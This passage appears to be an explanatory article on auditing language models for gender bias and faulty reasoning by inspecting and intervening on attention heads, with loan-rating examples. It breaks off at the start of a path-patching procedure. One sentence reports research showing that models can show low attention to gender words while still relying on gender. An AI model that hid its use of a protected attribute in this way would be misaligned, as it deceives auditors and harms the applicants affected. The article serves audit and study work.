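# Auditing AI models for bias and logical failure by inspecting their attention

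## Attention inside a transformer, and what an audit asks of it

An attention-based audit looks inside an AI model for signs that it treats people differently because of a trait such as gender, or that it reasons badly. These audits examine transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models and many image models. A transformer's attention heads move information from one part of an input to another. By inspecting them, an auditor can partly trace what the model drew on to produce an answer, though researchers disagree about how completely.

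In the running example of *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026), a bank uses a language model to rate loan applicants "Good" or "Bad" from a short description of their finances. The bank does not want the rating to depend on gender, and an outside auditor has to find out whether it does. The paper turns this into a requirement the auditor can test, which is that the prediction should stay the same whatever the applicant's gender. The example is simpler than real lending. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) points out that language models are not standard as standalone credit models and usually do worse than established methods on tables of numbers. A bank would more likely use one to extract signals from free text and feed them to another system.

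### From tokens to a rating

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in an image model, small patches of the picture. Each token gets a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers updates these vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translation, with vectors of 512 numbers and six layers in each half of the model. Later models have many more layers; GPT-3 has 96.

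Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its starting value and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. What one layer writes there stays until a later layer cancels it. At the last token, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Only the logits for "Good" and "Bad" matter to the bank. Subtracting the "Bad" logit from the "Good" logit gives the logit difference, which is positive when the applicant gets a "Good"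 and measures the margin between the two scores.

This layout is why attention is worth auditing. The word "female" is at one token, and the model produces the rating at another. Feed-forward layers cannot move information between tokens, so in a standard transformer the word can affect the rating only through at least one attention head. The harm may still happen outside that head, because the head may carry gender to the last token along with much other information, and a later feed-forward layer may then use gender to lower the rating.

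### What a head computes

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads running side by side (eight in the original model). From each token's residual stream, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with matrices that it acquired in training: a query, a key and a value. Stack these vectors for all the tokens into matrices Q, K and V, and the computation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

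where d is the length of a query or key vector. In words: to update one token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token it may read from, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. It divides each result by √d, which gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1, and these shares are the attention weights. The head then takes the average of the value vectors, weighted by those shares.

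Suppose a head at the last token of a loan application reads from three earlier tokens, and scores "female" 2, the income figure 1 and "rural" 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An auditor who printed this row of the attention pattern would see two thirds of the head's attention on the applicant's gender.

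Dividing by √d changes the attention weights a lot, because products of long vectors tend to be large. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries are random with variance 1, the product has variance d. Their heads used d = 64, so the divisor was 8, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 would have been 16, 8 and 0 before the division. Without it, softmax would have put more than 99.9% of the weight on the first token. Language models also stop a token from attending to later ones by setting those scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Order therefore matters to an auditor, because if the form states gender at the end, the income token can never attend to it.

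Elhage and colleagues show that separate matrices control where a head reads and what it writes. Queries and keys set the attention weights, while the value and output matrices determine what the head takes from a token and how it adds that to the destination's residual stream. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the same split to analyse its small models. In the three-token example, suppose that putting all the head's attention on "female" would lower the logit difference by 0.1, putting it all on the income figure would lower it by 2, and putting it all on "rural" would do nothing. With the actual weights, "female" lowers the logit difference by about 0.07 and income by about 0.49, so the token with most of the attention has about a seventh of the income figure's effect.

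*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as reading from the residual streams at earlier positions. Each stream soon holds information about more than its own word. By the middle of the network, the vector at the income token may also contain the applicant's gender, because an earlier head copied it there. A late head can then pick up the applicant's gender from the income token without attending to "female".

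The original transformer paper describes the heads' outputs as joined end to end and then multiplied by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head adding its own contribution to the residual stream independently. An auditor can therefore switch off a single head and leave the rest running. Kadem and Zheng (2026) observe in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that this makes systematic causal tests possible. The heads are independent only within a layer, because later layers take in the altered sum and may respond to it, sometimes by making up for what is missing.

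### What counts as bias, and as a logical failure

"Bias" has many meanings, so an auditor has to pick one before starting. The workable definition is a systematic change in a model's output caused by a protected attribute, such as gender, or by a stand-in for it. Whether the change is unlawful is a separate question. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, likewise distinguish a systematic shift from the judgement that it is unfair. They run each application through the model in two versions that differ in one attribute, then look at the pairs where the decision flips. If flips in one direction clearly outnumber flips in the other, the attribute is shifting decisions, but a roughly even split gives no sign of a systematic effect.

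In the loan case, direct use means that the rating tends to change when the auditor replaces the word "female" in the application with "male". If the bank deletes the gender field, the application may still contain a first name, a women's college or a break in employment, and a model that responds to these as signs of gender is using a stand-in. Cyberey and colleagues warn that a model that looks unbiased when a tester swaps only the explicit gender words can still respond to other words that encode gender.

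Unequal outcomes are a separate matter, and here they mean that the women who apply to the bank get "Good" less often than the men. Direct use of gender or a stand-in for it could produce that gap, but so could a model that responds only to income, if the women who apply earn less. The gap can also be zero in a model that uses gender, if being female raises the rating in one income band and lowers it in another.

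The usual score for an outside test, in slightly simplified notation, is Δ(A, B) = Φ(A) − Φ(B). Φ(A) is the average result, such as the share of "Good" ratings, over a set of applications in which the tester has set the gender to A, and Φ(B) is the average for the same applications with the gender set to B. The finances are the same in both sets, so a difference in income cannot produce the score. The score measures only the effect of what the tester edited, so it misses the effect of any proxy for gender that the tester left unchanged.

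Income is correlated with gender, so an auditor who treats every correlated feature as a stand-in for a protected attribute will find bias in practically any credit model. The bank and the auditor therefore need to agree beforehand on which features the model may use. No one would include a record number, but *Accept or Deny?* (2025) reports that a tool that estimates each token's influence pointed to the Loan_ID column in most decisions on US loan data. A model that relies on a record number will judge credit poorly, but it is biased only if the number happens to correlate with a protected attribute.

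It is unclear how much bias an auditor should expect to find. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on loan applications, and five of them favoured female applicants by about 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, mostly without citing gender in their written reasoning. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five newer models 40,726 requests in hiring, lending and medical triage, with names as the only signal of race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. Both results can be right, because names are a weak signal, the models differ, and Vohra and Ravikiran switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, while Arcuschin and colleagues relied on it. An auditor should confirm that a model shows a gender effect before looking inside it for the source.

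A model commits a logical failure when it draws a conclusion that does not follow from the premises, or rejects one that does, whether or not the premises and conclusion are true. Suppose a model is told that a bank rates every applicant with a recent default "Bad", and that a particular applicant is rated "Bad". If it concludes that he recently defaulted, it has failed even if he did, because the policy allows other reasons for the rating. Now suppose the premises are that all rural borrowers repay and that this borrower is rural. The first premise is false, but it still follows that this borrower will repay. A model that calls the argument invalid because some rural borrowers default has also failed.

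An auditor therefore can't determine whether a model's reasoning is sound by checking whether its answers are true. Bias and logical failure can also occur together. A model might accept an argument about a thin credit file when the applicant is a man but reject the same argument when the applicant is a woman, and the auditor would then have both faults to report.

### Three claims of rising strength

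Suppose the auditor has found a head that looks involved. There are three things the audit might go on to claim:

1. The head attends to the applicant's gender.
2. The head affects the rating.
3. The head is why the model rates women and men differently (or, in an audit of reasoning, why it draws the invalid conclusion).

An auditor can establish the first claim by reading the attention weights alone, but the worked example shows that this claim implies little. Kadem and Zheng review experiments in which removing heads with high attention weights hardly changed performance.

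Testing the second claim requires an intervention. The auditor can ablate the head, which means removing its contribution, or patch it, which means copying in its values from another run, and then check whether the logit difference changes. If it does, the head affects the rating, but so does any head that carries information about income. The first two claims together therefore do not establish the third. The head in the worked example puts two thirds of its attention on "female" and affects the rating, but nearly all of its effect comes from the income token, so removing the head might leave the gap between women and men unchanged.

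For the third claim, the auditor has to show that a gap exists and that this head helps cause it. Changing the gender on an application should change the head's output, and restoring only that output to its original value should shrink the gap. Restoring the outputs of randomly chosen heads in the same layers should not shrink it.

Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England staff writing in their own names, describe a case where only one of the second and third claims holds. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. Approval rates were 27.13% and 27.27%. The decision differed in just 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other. Inside the model, though, the average difference between the two groups' residual streams grew through the layers until the last one, where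 it almost vanished. The researchers then added this average difference, magnified up to 40 times, to the residual streams of 32 approved applications with White names. In some middle layers, this turned nearly every approval into a refusal. Applying the opposite change to refused applications with Black names was much less effective at producing approvals.

Tripathy and Buckmann call the hidden signal decision-relevant. Their evidence for the second claim is good, though it concerns a direction in the residual stream and not any particular head. It cannot support the third claim, because the approval rates were practically equal and there was no difference in treatment to explain. The push they applied was also many times the natural size, so it shows what the model can do under a strong intervention, which may not be what it does with an ordinary application.

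*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of slippage more generally, using a ladder from the theory of causation. The ladder runs from associations to the effects of interventions and then to counterfactuals (what would have happened with this same input if something inside the model had been different). Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. The auditor's claims roughly fit these levels. The third claim, when it concerns a single refused applicant, is a counterfactual, and Joshi and colleagues think such claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. An auditor can rerun the same application as often as necessary, which a doctor cannot do with a patient, so this view may seem too pessimistic. They would reply that the result depends on what the auditor holds fixed in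 the rest of the model, and that a different set of components might do the same job.

Overstatement of this sort seems to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on how models work internally, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attributed this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments. Readers of an audit have less reason to excuse loose wording, because they may act on a causal claim.

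The same gap appears in reasoning. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic, which is at least close to logic. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing a set of five heads badly damaged the model's ability to add and subtract clock times and did much less harm to other tasks. Restoring the leading head's normal values while the model processed the question repaired 82% of the damage. To test whether this head signals which operation to perform, Quirke copied its values from an addition question into a subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but a control that copied values between two questions with the same operation produced a larger rise of 1.338. The head matters for clock arithmetic, but it passes on broad context from the question, with no sign of a separate instruction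 to add.

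## Reading attention weights

Auditors can read attention weights without changing the model, so this evidence about its internal workings takes little effort to collect, but they can easily overinterpret it.

### Recording and comparing patterns

The auditor runs an application through the model and saves every head's attention pattern. Much of today's fast attention code never stores these patterns, so the auditor often has to switch to a slower version. Some models also have layers with no ordinary attention pattern to save. The base version of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and those 144 heads produce 5.76 million attention weights on a 200-token application.

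There are too many weights to read individually, so the auditor has to reduce each head's weights to a score. For the bank's model, a natural score is the average weight, over a few hundred applications, that the head puts on "female" or "male" when it updates the last token, where the model outputs its rating. Sorting the heads by this score gives a shortlist. Some heads attend to whatever is in a certain place on a form, so the auditor should check high scores by putting another field in that place. If a head gives "female" 0.4 and also gives "tenant" 0.4 when the housing field is there instead, it probably reads form entries in general. The auditor should also list the heads that attend to the gender word while updating other tokens, because one of them may copy gender to the income token, where a later head can read it.

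Next, the auditor changes "female" to "male", leaves the rest of the application alone and runs the model again. The two words should have the same number of tokens, or the later tokens shift position and the attention patterns no longer line up. Suppose a head gives a missed payment a weight of 0.30 when the applicant is a woman and 0.12 when the applicant is a man. That head is worth examining further even if it barely attends to the gender word.

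The missed payment may have lost weight only because "male" attracts more attention than "female", since the weights must sum to 1. The auditor can test this innocent explanation first by dividing the weight on the missed payment by the weight on the income figure in each run. That ratio depends only on the scores of those two tokens, so if it changes between the runs, information about gender has reached the head's query or one of those two keys.

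A head can contribute to bias even if its attention pattern is the same in both runs. For example, it could put a weight of 0.67 on "female" in one run and on "male" in the other, but pass on a different vector each time.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares runs in which a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with runs in which it used the word anyway. In the conditions that produced most of the failures, the forbidden word in the instruction got an average attention weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the words "Do not" got 0.006 in both. An auditor working from these averages would have seen almost no difference between the two groups, though averaging over heads could have hidden differences between individual heads.

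### What else the head does

A shortlist of heads that attend to gender words doesn't show what those heads normally do. In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic present an interactive tool for investigating this. The user picks a head from a scatter plot whose axes can show measures such as the head's layer or how often it copies from earlier repetitions. HeadVis then displays passages from a large text collection where that head's attention is strongest, and the user can hover over a token to see where the head reads from.

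The tool can also break down the score behind a single attention weight into a sum over pairs of features. Features are directions in the model's internal values that a separately trained network has picked out, and they often match a recognisable concept. In each pair, one feature belongs to the token that the head is updating and the other to the token it reads from. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had already described how to explain attention patterns through such pairs.

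One head that Luger and colleagues examined, in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5, has three unrelated functions. Earlier work had found that it helps to compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Using HeadVis, the researchers saw that it also connects the two tokens into which the model splits a year, attending from "776" back to "1" in 1776, and the parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". When they plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours fell into separate clusters. But when they tried one year after another in a fixed sentence, they found that the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed.

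If an auditor had shown this head only dates, it would have looked like a date head. An auditor of loan applications could easily make the same mistake, because a head that attends to "female" may look like a gender head if the auditor has never seen it on other text. Names could also mislead an auditor who compares applicants from two ethnic groups. Tokenizers tend to split rare surnames into pieces, and a head that joins pieces of words would attend strongly within a split surname but would have no pieces to join in a surname that is a single token. The auditor might mistake that difference for sensitivity to ethnicity.

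Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now offers HeadVis for 37 models and more than 36,000 heads. Anthropic has also released the code in its *headvis* repository, as a reference implementation that it does not maintain. Anthropic's own version lets users type in any text and see a head's attention on it, but the released code lacks this function. An auditor starting from that code would have to add it to compare paired applications.

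Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at only one pair of tokens at a time. Their case studies would therefore miss a head that follows a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B", which it can do just by scoring A higher. In lending, such a head might attend to the job title when it is present and to the applicant's gender only when the job title is missing. An auditor who tested it on complete applications would see almost no attention to gender.

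### Why a weight is not an influence

A head with the same attention weights as the one in the earlier loan example multiplies each token's weight by the vector it would write if it read from that token alone, then adds the results to the residual stream. The unweighted vectors can have very different lengths.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of the vector at full attention | Length of what the head adds |
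|---|---|---|---|
| "female" | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| income figure | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| "rural" | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |

The head gives "rural" less than a seventh of the attention it gives "female", yet writes nearly seven times as much from "rural". The last column is a length-scaled weight, the kind of measure HeadVis uses to choose which token pairs to plot. It is a better guide than the raw weight, but it ignores direction, and the rating depends on how far the added vector points along the direction that separates "Good" from "Bad". A long vector at right angles to that direction doesn't change the logit difference unless a later layer uses it.

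Length-scaling also deals with heads that are mostly idle. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. In trained language models, many heads then put most of their attention on the first token or on punctuation, and write very little from those tokens. If a head puts 0.97 of its attention on the first token, where the full-attention vector has length 0.05, and 0.02 on "female", where it has length 4, the contributions are about 0.05 and 0.08. "Female" contributes more, even though it looks negligible on an attention map.

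Some analysts drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights, which can mislead in the opposite direction. If a head puts 0.98 of its attention on the first token, 0.01 on "female" and 0.01 on everything else, then after rescaling "female" appears to get half of the head's attention, even though the head may be doing nothing.

All of this concerns a single head, and information usually passes through several. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 as a way to combine weights across layers. For each layer, rollout averages the heads' patterns into one table, A. It then mixes that table half and half with the identity matrix I, to allow for the fact that each token also keeps its own residual stream:

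Ã = ½A + ½I

Multiplying these tables, from the last layer back to the first, gives an estimate of how much each final vector draws on each original token.

A two-layer example shows how rollout works. In layer 1, the income token gives 0.4 of its attention to "female" and 0.6 to itself, while the last token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the last token splits its attention evenly between the income token and itself, so a map of that layer alone would show no attention from the last token to "female". Rollout halves the weight linking "female" to income, from 0.4 to 0.2, and the weight linking income to the last token, from 0.5 to 0.25. It then multiplies the results, so by this method the last token gets 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 of its content from "female". Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the same weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from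 each input token to the end.

Rollout therefore captures an indirect route that doesn't appear in any single attention pattern. It still leaves out the feed-forward layers and everything in the table above except the weights. Because it averages the heads, a head that contributes little counts as much as one that contributes a lot. Rollout also can't show whether "female" raised or lowered the rating, because all its entries are zero or positive.

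### The dispute over "explanation"

Researchers argued publicly about attention weights in 2019, starting with their use in recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and moving the attention to other words should change the prediction. They trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. In most of the models, a recurrent network processed the text in both directions, so each word's vector already reflected its neighbours. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors into one, which the model used to make its prediction.

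To check whether attention reflects importance, they ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a word, and the other on how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. In a simpler model, where each word's vector reflected only that word, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. This contrast may be the paper's most useful result for an auditor, since a transformer mixes information between tokens in every layer.

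Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of the trained models. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping a text classifier's output within 0.01. For one negative film review, the original attention concentrated on "waste", but an alternative that concentrated on "was" gave the same score. There were exceptions, such as a model that recognised diabetes from a patient's hospital notes. A few words strongly indicated the diagnosis, and moving the attention off them changed the prediction.

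"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that gradients and deletion are not ground truth, and that a long tail of irrelevant words could have lowered their correlations with attention. It considers this unlikely to be the full explanation, because gradients and deletion agreed much better with each other. It also acknowledges that the model itself might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

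In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's ranking comparison convincing but objected to how they replaced the attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the model fixed, whereas a real model has to produce all its weights with one set of parameters. Choosing weights separately makes alternatives easy to find, because an average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and there are endless ways to average 179 vectors and get the same yes-or-no answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer an explanation without being the only one.

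They proposed four tests:

- **Is attention needed at all?** They forced the models to attend equally to every word. On one set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with 1 as the best) hardly moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, while on the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- **How much do the weights vary anyway?** They retrained the same model from eight random starting points. The weights were surprisingly stable for one set of film reviews, but for patients without diabetes they varied a lot.
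- **Are the weights any use to another model?** They gave the weights to a simple network that looks at each word in isolation. On the diabetes task this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.753 with the original model's.
- **Can one model produce misleading weights throughout?** They trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. This worked, with F1 scores on a par with the originals, although the weights did not move as far as Jain and Wallace's had. The new weights were mostly poor guides for the simple network, which scored 0.503 with them on the diabetes task.

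Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model can reach much the same predictions with quite different attention. They wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a decision, meaning the one that describes what actually produced it. They defended the weaker idea that attention can provide a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to a person. A plausible explanation may be enough for someone debugging a model, but an auditor needs a faithful one. The two papers disagree less about whether attention provides a faithful explanation than their titles suggest.

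An auditor also cannot clear a model just because its attention heads give little weight to gender words. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can do this and still rely on gender.

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, but says they can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input. *Semantic Gravity Wells* calls attention weights a "routing" signal that does not directly indicate whether the model uses the information. Kadem and Zheng trace how the field moved from visualising heads to intervening on them, a stronger test because it shows what changes when a head is removed.

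The most direct evidence on bias comes from Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They had five language models judge whether online comments were toxic, then swapped the words for race, gender or religion in each comment and recorded how far the predicted probability moved. They tested whether 16 variants of explanation methods, including raw attention, rollout and flow, gave those words high scores in the same comments where the swap moved the probability.

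Deleting the word and watching the output worked best for BERT, and gradient methods that keep only the size of the effect worked best for Qwen3-4B, a newer chat model. The attention methods did better than gradient methods that try to track its sign, but they were not among the best. In versions of BERT that the researchers had retrained to be less biased, attention scores became much worse at flagging the remaining biased predictions, while deletion still worked well.

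Wang and colleagues also tried using the explanations to pick the fairest of several models. No explanation method consistently did as well as running the swap test on a few hundred other comments, which usually takes fewer resources. So if an auditor can swap words and watch the output, attention weights add little to the detection of bias. They are more useful as a hint about where in the model to intervene once the auditor knows it is biased.

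### Fairness attribution and stand-ins

Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, get more out of attention weights by changing them. They built a classifier with a single attention layer directly over its inputs, which can be the columns of a table or the words of a text. To find out how much one input contributes to unequal outcomes, they set its attention weight to zero for everybody and measure the gap between groups again:

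contribution of input k = SPD(original model) − SPD(model with the weight on k set to zero)

The statistical parity difference (SPD) is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of people who get the favourable outcome. If the gap between men and women is 12 percentage points with the postcode as an input and 5 points without it, the postcode contributes 7 points. A negative contribution means that the input was reducing the gap.

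Mehrabi and colleagues tested this on artificial data containing a stand-in for the protected attribute. Half of the people have the stand-in. The protected attribute is present in 90% of those with the stand-in and 10% of those without it, and the true outcome is favourable for 70% of those with the stand-in and 30% of those without it. A sensible model relies on the stand-in because it is the best predictor available. A model that approved only people with the stand-in would approve 90% of the people with the protected attribute and 10% of the rest, without using the attribute itself. The results roughly matched this arithmetic. Setting the attention weight on the protected attribute to zero made little difference to the gap in approval rates between the two groups, whereas doing the same to the stand-in sharply reduced both the gap and the model's accuracy.

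An auditor who checked only the attention to the protected attribute would have examined the wrong feature. However, the score measures how much a feature contributes to unequal outcomes, but it does not measure bias. If women earned less than men, income would get a high score in most lending data, even if the bank and the auditor had agreed that the model may use it.

The method also worked on text. Mehrabi and colleagues trained their classifier to tell nurses from dentists using short biographies. The share of nurses it classified correctly differed by 19 percentage points between women and men. Removing names and gendered words before training cut this gap to about 6 points. Training on the full text and then reducing the attention weights on gendered words cut it to 2.5 points, while accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 95.1%.

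Results like these do not carry over directly to a large language model. In the purpose-built classifier, an input can affect the prediction only through its one attention weight, so setting that weight to zero removes the input completely. A transformer has hundreds or thousands of heads, and if one stops attending to "female", others may still pass the information on. Mehrabi and colleagues also cite Wiegreffe and Pinter as having proved that attention is explanation, which is more than that paper claims. Mehrabi and colleagues' own results do not depend on such a proof, because they come from changing the weights and measuring the effect.

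Proxies for a protected attribute such as gender are harder to find in free text than in a table. Mehrabi and colleagues could set each column of a table to zero in turn, but in an application letter, gender may show in anything from a first name to the general style, and the auditor has no complete list to check. Information about gender can also spread from the word that revealed it to the model's representations of other words.

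Luger and colleagues had the same problem with another head in Claude Haiku 3.5, which tends to attend between places that do not belong together. They gave the model 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. In ordinary text, its behaviour was baffling. In one passage, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a remark about having had a real laugh, with a weight of 0.87.

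The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had read from that name and written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a", which the later head partly responded to. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" dropped to 0.08. With 51 other African countries the median was 0.27, so the Zambian information does not fully account for the original 0.87.

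In a loan application, a head could similarly read the applicant's gender from a comma. An attention map would show the head attending to punctuation, and an auditor would probably dismiss it as idle. Breaking the attention score down into features could reveal the gender information at the comma, but only if the auditor had a set of features for that model and one of them corresponded to gender. Without such a feature, the auditor can change a suspected proxy for gender, such as the first name, and look for heads whose patterns or outputs change at any token. This produces a longer list of heads than searching for attention to "female", and most of them will probably have no effect on the rating.

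## Testing heads and paths by intervention

When a head's attention pattern gives an auditor a reason to examine it, the next step is to change the head and see whether the rating changes. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) shows why this step is needed. In a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, two first-layer heads concentrated their attention to almost the same degree, but only one had a large effect on the predictions when ablated.

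### Removing a head

Zero ablation is the simplest test. The auditor runs the model on each application in a set and records the logit difference, then runs it again with one head's output set to zero. The result is the average change in the logit difference. Kadem and Zheng describe how Paul Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for each of BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed very little.

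Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Suppose a head adds 2.1 to the logit difference for men and 1.9 for women. Zeroing it lowers everyone's score by about 2, which makes the head look very important, although its effect differs by only 0.2 between men and women. Later layers may also rely on that constant 2 and behave oddly without it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy, perhaps for this reason, and used mean ablation instead. In mean ablation, the auditor replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of applications. In the example, this keeps the constant 2 and removes only the variation around it.

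The auditor has to choose the reference set with care. If everyone in it is a woman, the average still carries "female", and the ablation leaves in place the information it should remove. The term "mean-ablating" can also refer to a different method. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses it to mean making a head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it can read, in which case the head's output still depends on the application.

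### Patching between two applications

Ablation removes everything that varies in a head's output, including income along with gender. Activation patching can isolate one difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a general procedure, which looks like this for the bank's model:

1. Write two applications that differ only in the gender word and have the same number of tokens.
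2. Run the man's application (the clean input) and save every head's output. Suppose the logit difference is 3, a comfortable "Good".
3. Run the woman's application (the altered input). Suppose the logit difference is −1, a "Bad".
4. Run the woman's application again, but overwrite one head's output with the value saved from the man's run. Let the rest of the model compute as usual.
5. Read off the new logit difference. Suppose it is 1.

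The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

share restored = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5

This head restores half of the effect of changing the gender word. The auditor repeats steps 4 and 5 for every head and averages each head's share over many pairs of applications. The shares need not add up to 1, because an early head may act through a later one, and the same effect is then counted in both shares.

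A patch can only reveal heads that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Some heads may help identify the text as a loan application. They do the same thing in both runs, so they score zero, even if the model could not produce a rating without them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a run about the Louvre locates the parts of a model that handle the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation locates those that handle the language. An auditor who swaps first names instead of gender words may likewise find different heads. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a result.

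A high score also needs controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. One patches the same number of random heads from outside the circuit, and the other copies values from a prompt that follows the same rule with different words. For the loan model, the second control would copy the head's output from the application of another man with different finances. If the woman's rating still rises, the first man's particular income cannot be the reason. Copying from another woman's application should leave the rating roughly unchanged. Quirke's clock-arithmetic head failed this last kind of control.

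### Necessary and sufficient

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean values into the altered run to test whether a head is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Noising copies the woman's value into the man's run to test whether the head's normal value is necessary to keep his rating up. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric.

Suppose two heads both carry gender to the last token, and a later layer lowers the rating in response. The results depend on how that layer combines them:

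| The later layer lowers the rating if | Man's value for one head copied into the woman's run (normally −1) | Woman's value for one head copied into the man's run (normally 3) |
|---|---|---|
| either head carries "female" | −1, no change | −1, full effect |
| both heads carry "female" | 3, full effect | 3, no change |

In the top row, each head is necessary for the man's "Good" but not sufficient to give the woman a "Good", because the other head still carries "female". An auditor who ran only the first test would therefore clear both heads. In the bottom row, each head is sufficient but not necessary, so an auditor who ran only the second test would clear both. An auditor who patches both heads together finds the effect in both rows and in both directions.

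In a bias audit, the choice of which run to call clean is arbitrary because neither applicant is the "correct" one. If the auditor had called the woman's application clean, the two experiments would have swapped names, and a "necessary" head would have been called "sufficient". A report should therefore state which values went into which run.

Showing that a head is sufficient also reveals little about where the gender information came from. A late head's output in the man's run reflects what earlier heads did, so patching it may completely restore his rating without identifying the head that first picked up "male."

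Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, scored removal and recovery separately for the same sets of heads. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open research model with 384 heads, strings with different numbers of two symbols and measured how the mix shifted the model's preference between two answer words. With one ordering of the symbols, ablating a single head removed 91% of the effect, and patching it recovered 97%. With another ordering, even ablating 12 heads removed only 66%, and patching them recovered only 76%. Ablating matched random heads removed 2% to 7%.

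Li and colleagues then tried the method on ordinary language, asking the model to judge which of two states more reports supported. Ablating eight heads that they had chosen using only symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets of the same size in the same layers. This comparison was needed because removing any eight heads might have lowered accuracy by as much. They also warn that a good recovery score does not show that the heads form a self-sufficient circuit, because the rest of the model is still running during the patch.

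### Following a path

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it. Suppose an early head copies gender to the income token, and a late head reads the income token when updating the last one. Patching either could raise the woman's rating, but that would not show that the first feeds the second. Path patching tests this by changing only what one component sends to another. Wang and colleagues introduced it with a sender head, a receiver head and two inputs. In the loan case, the steps are:

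1. Run both applications and save every head's output.
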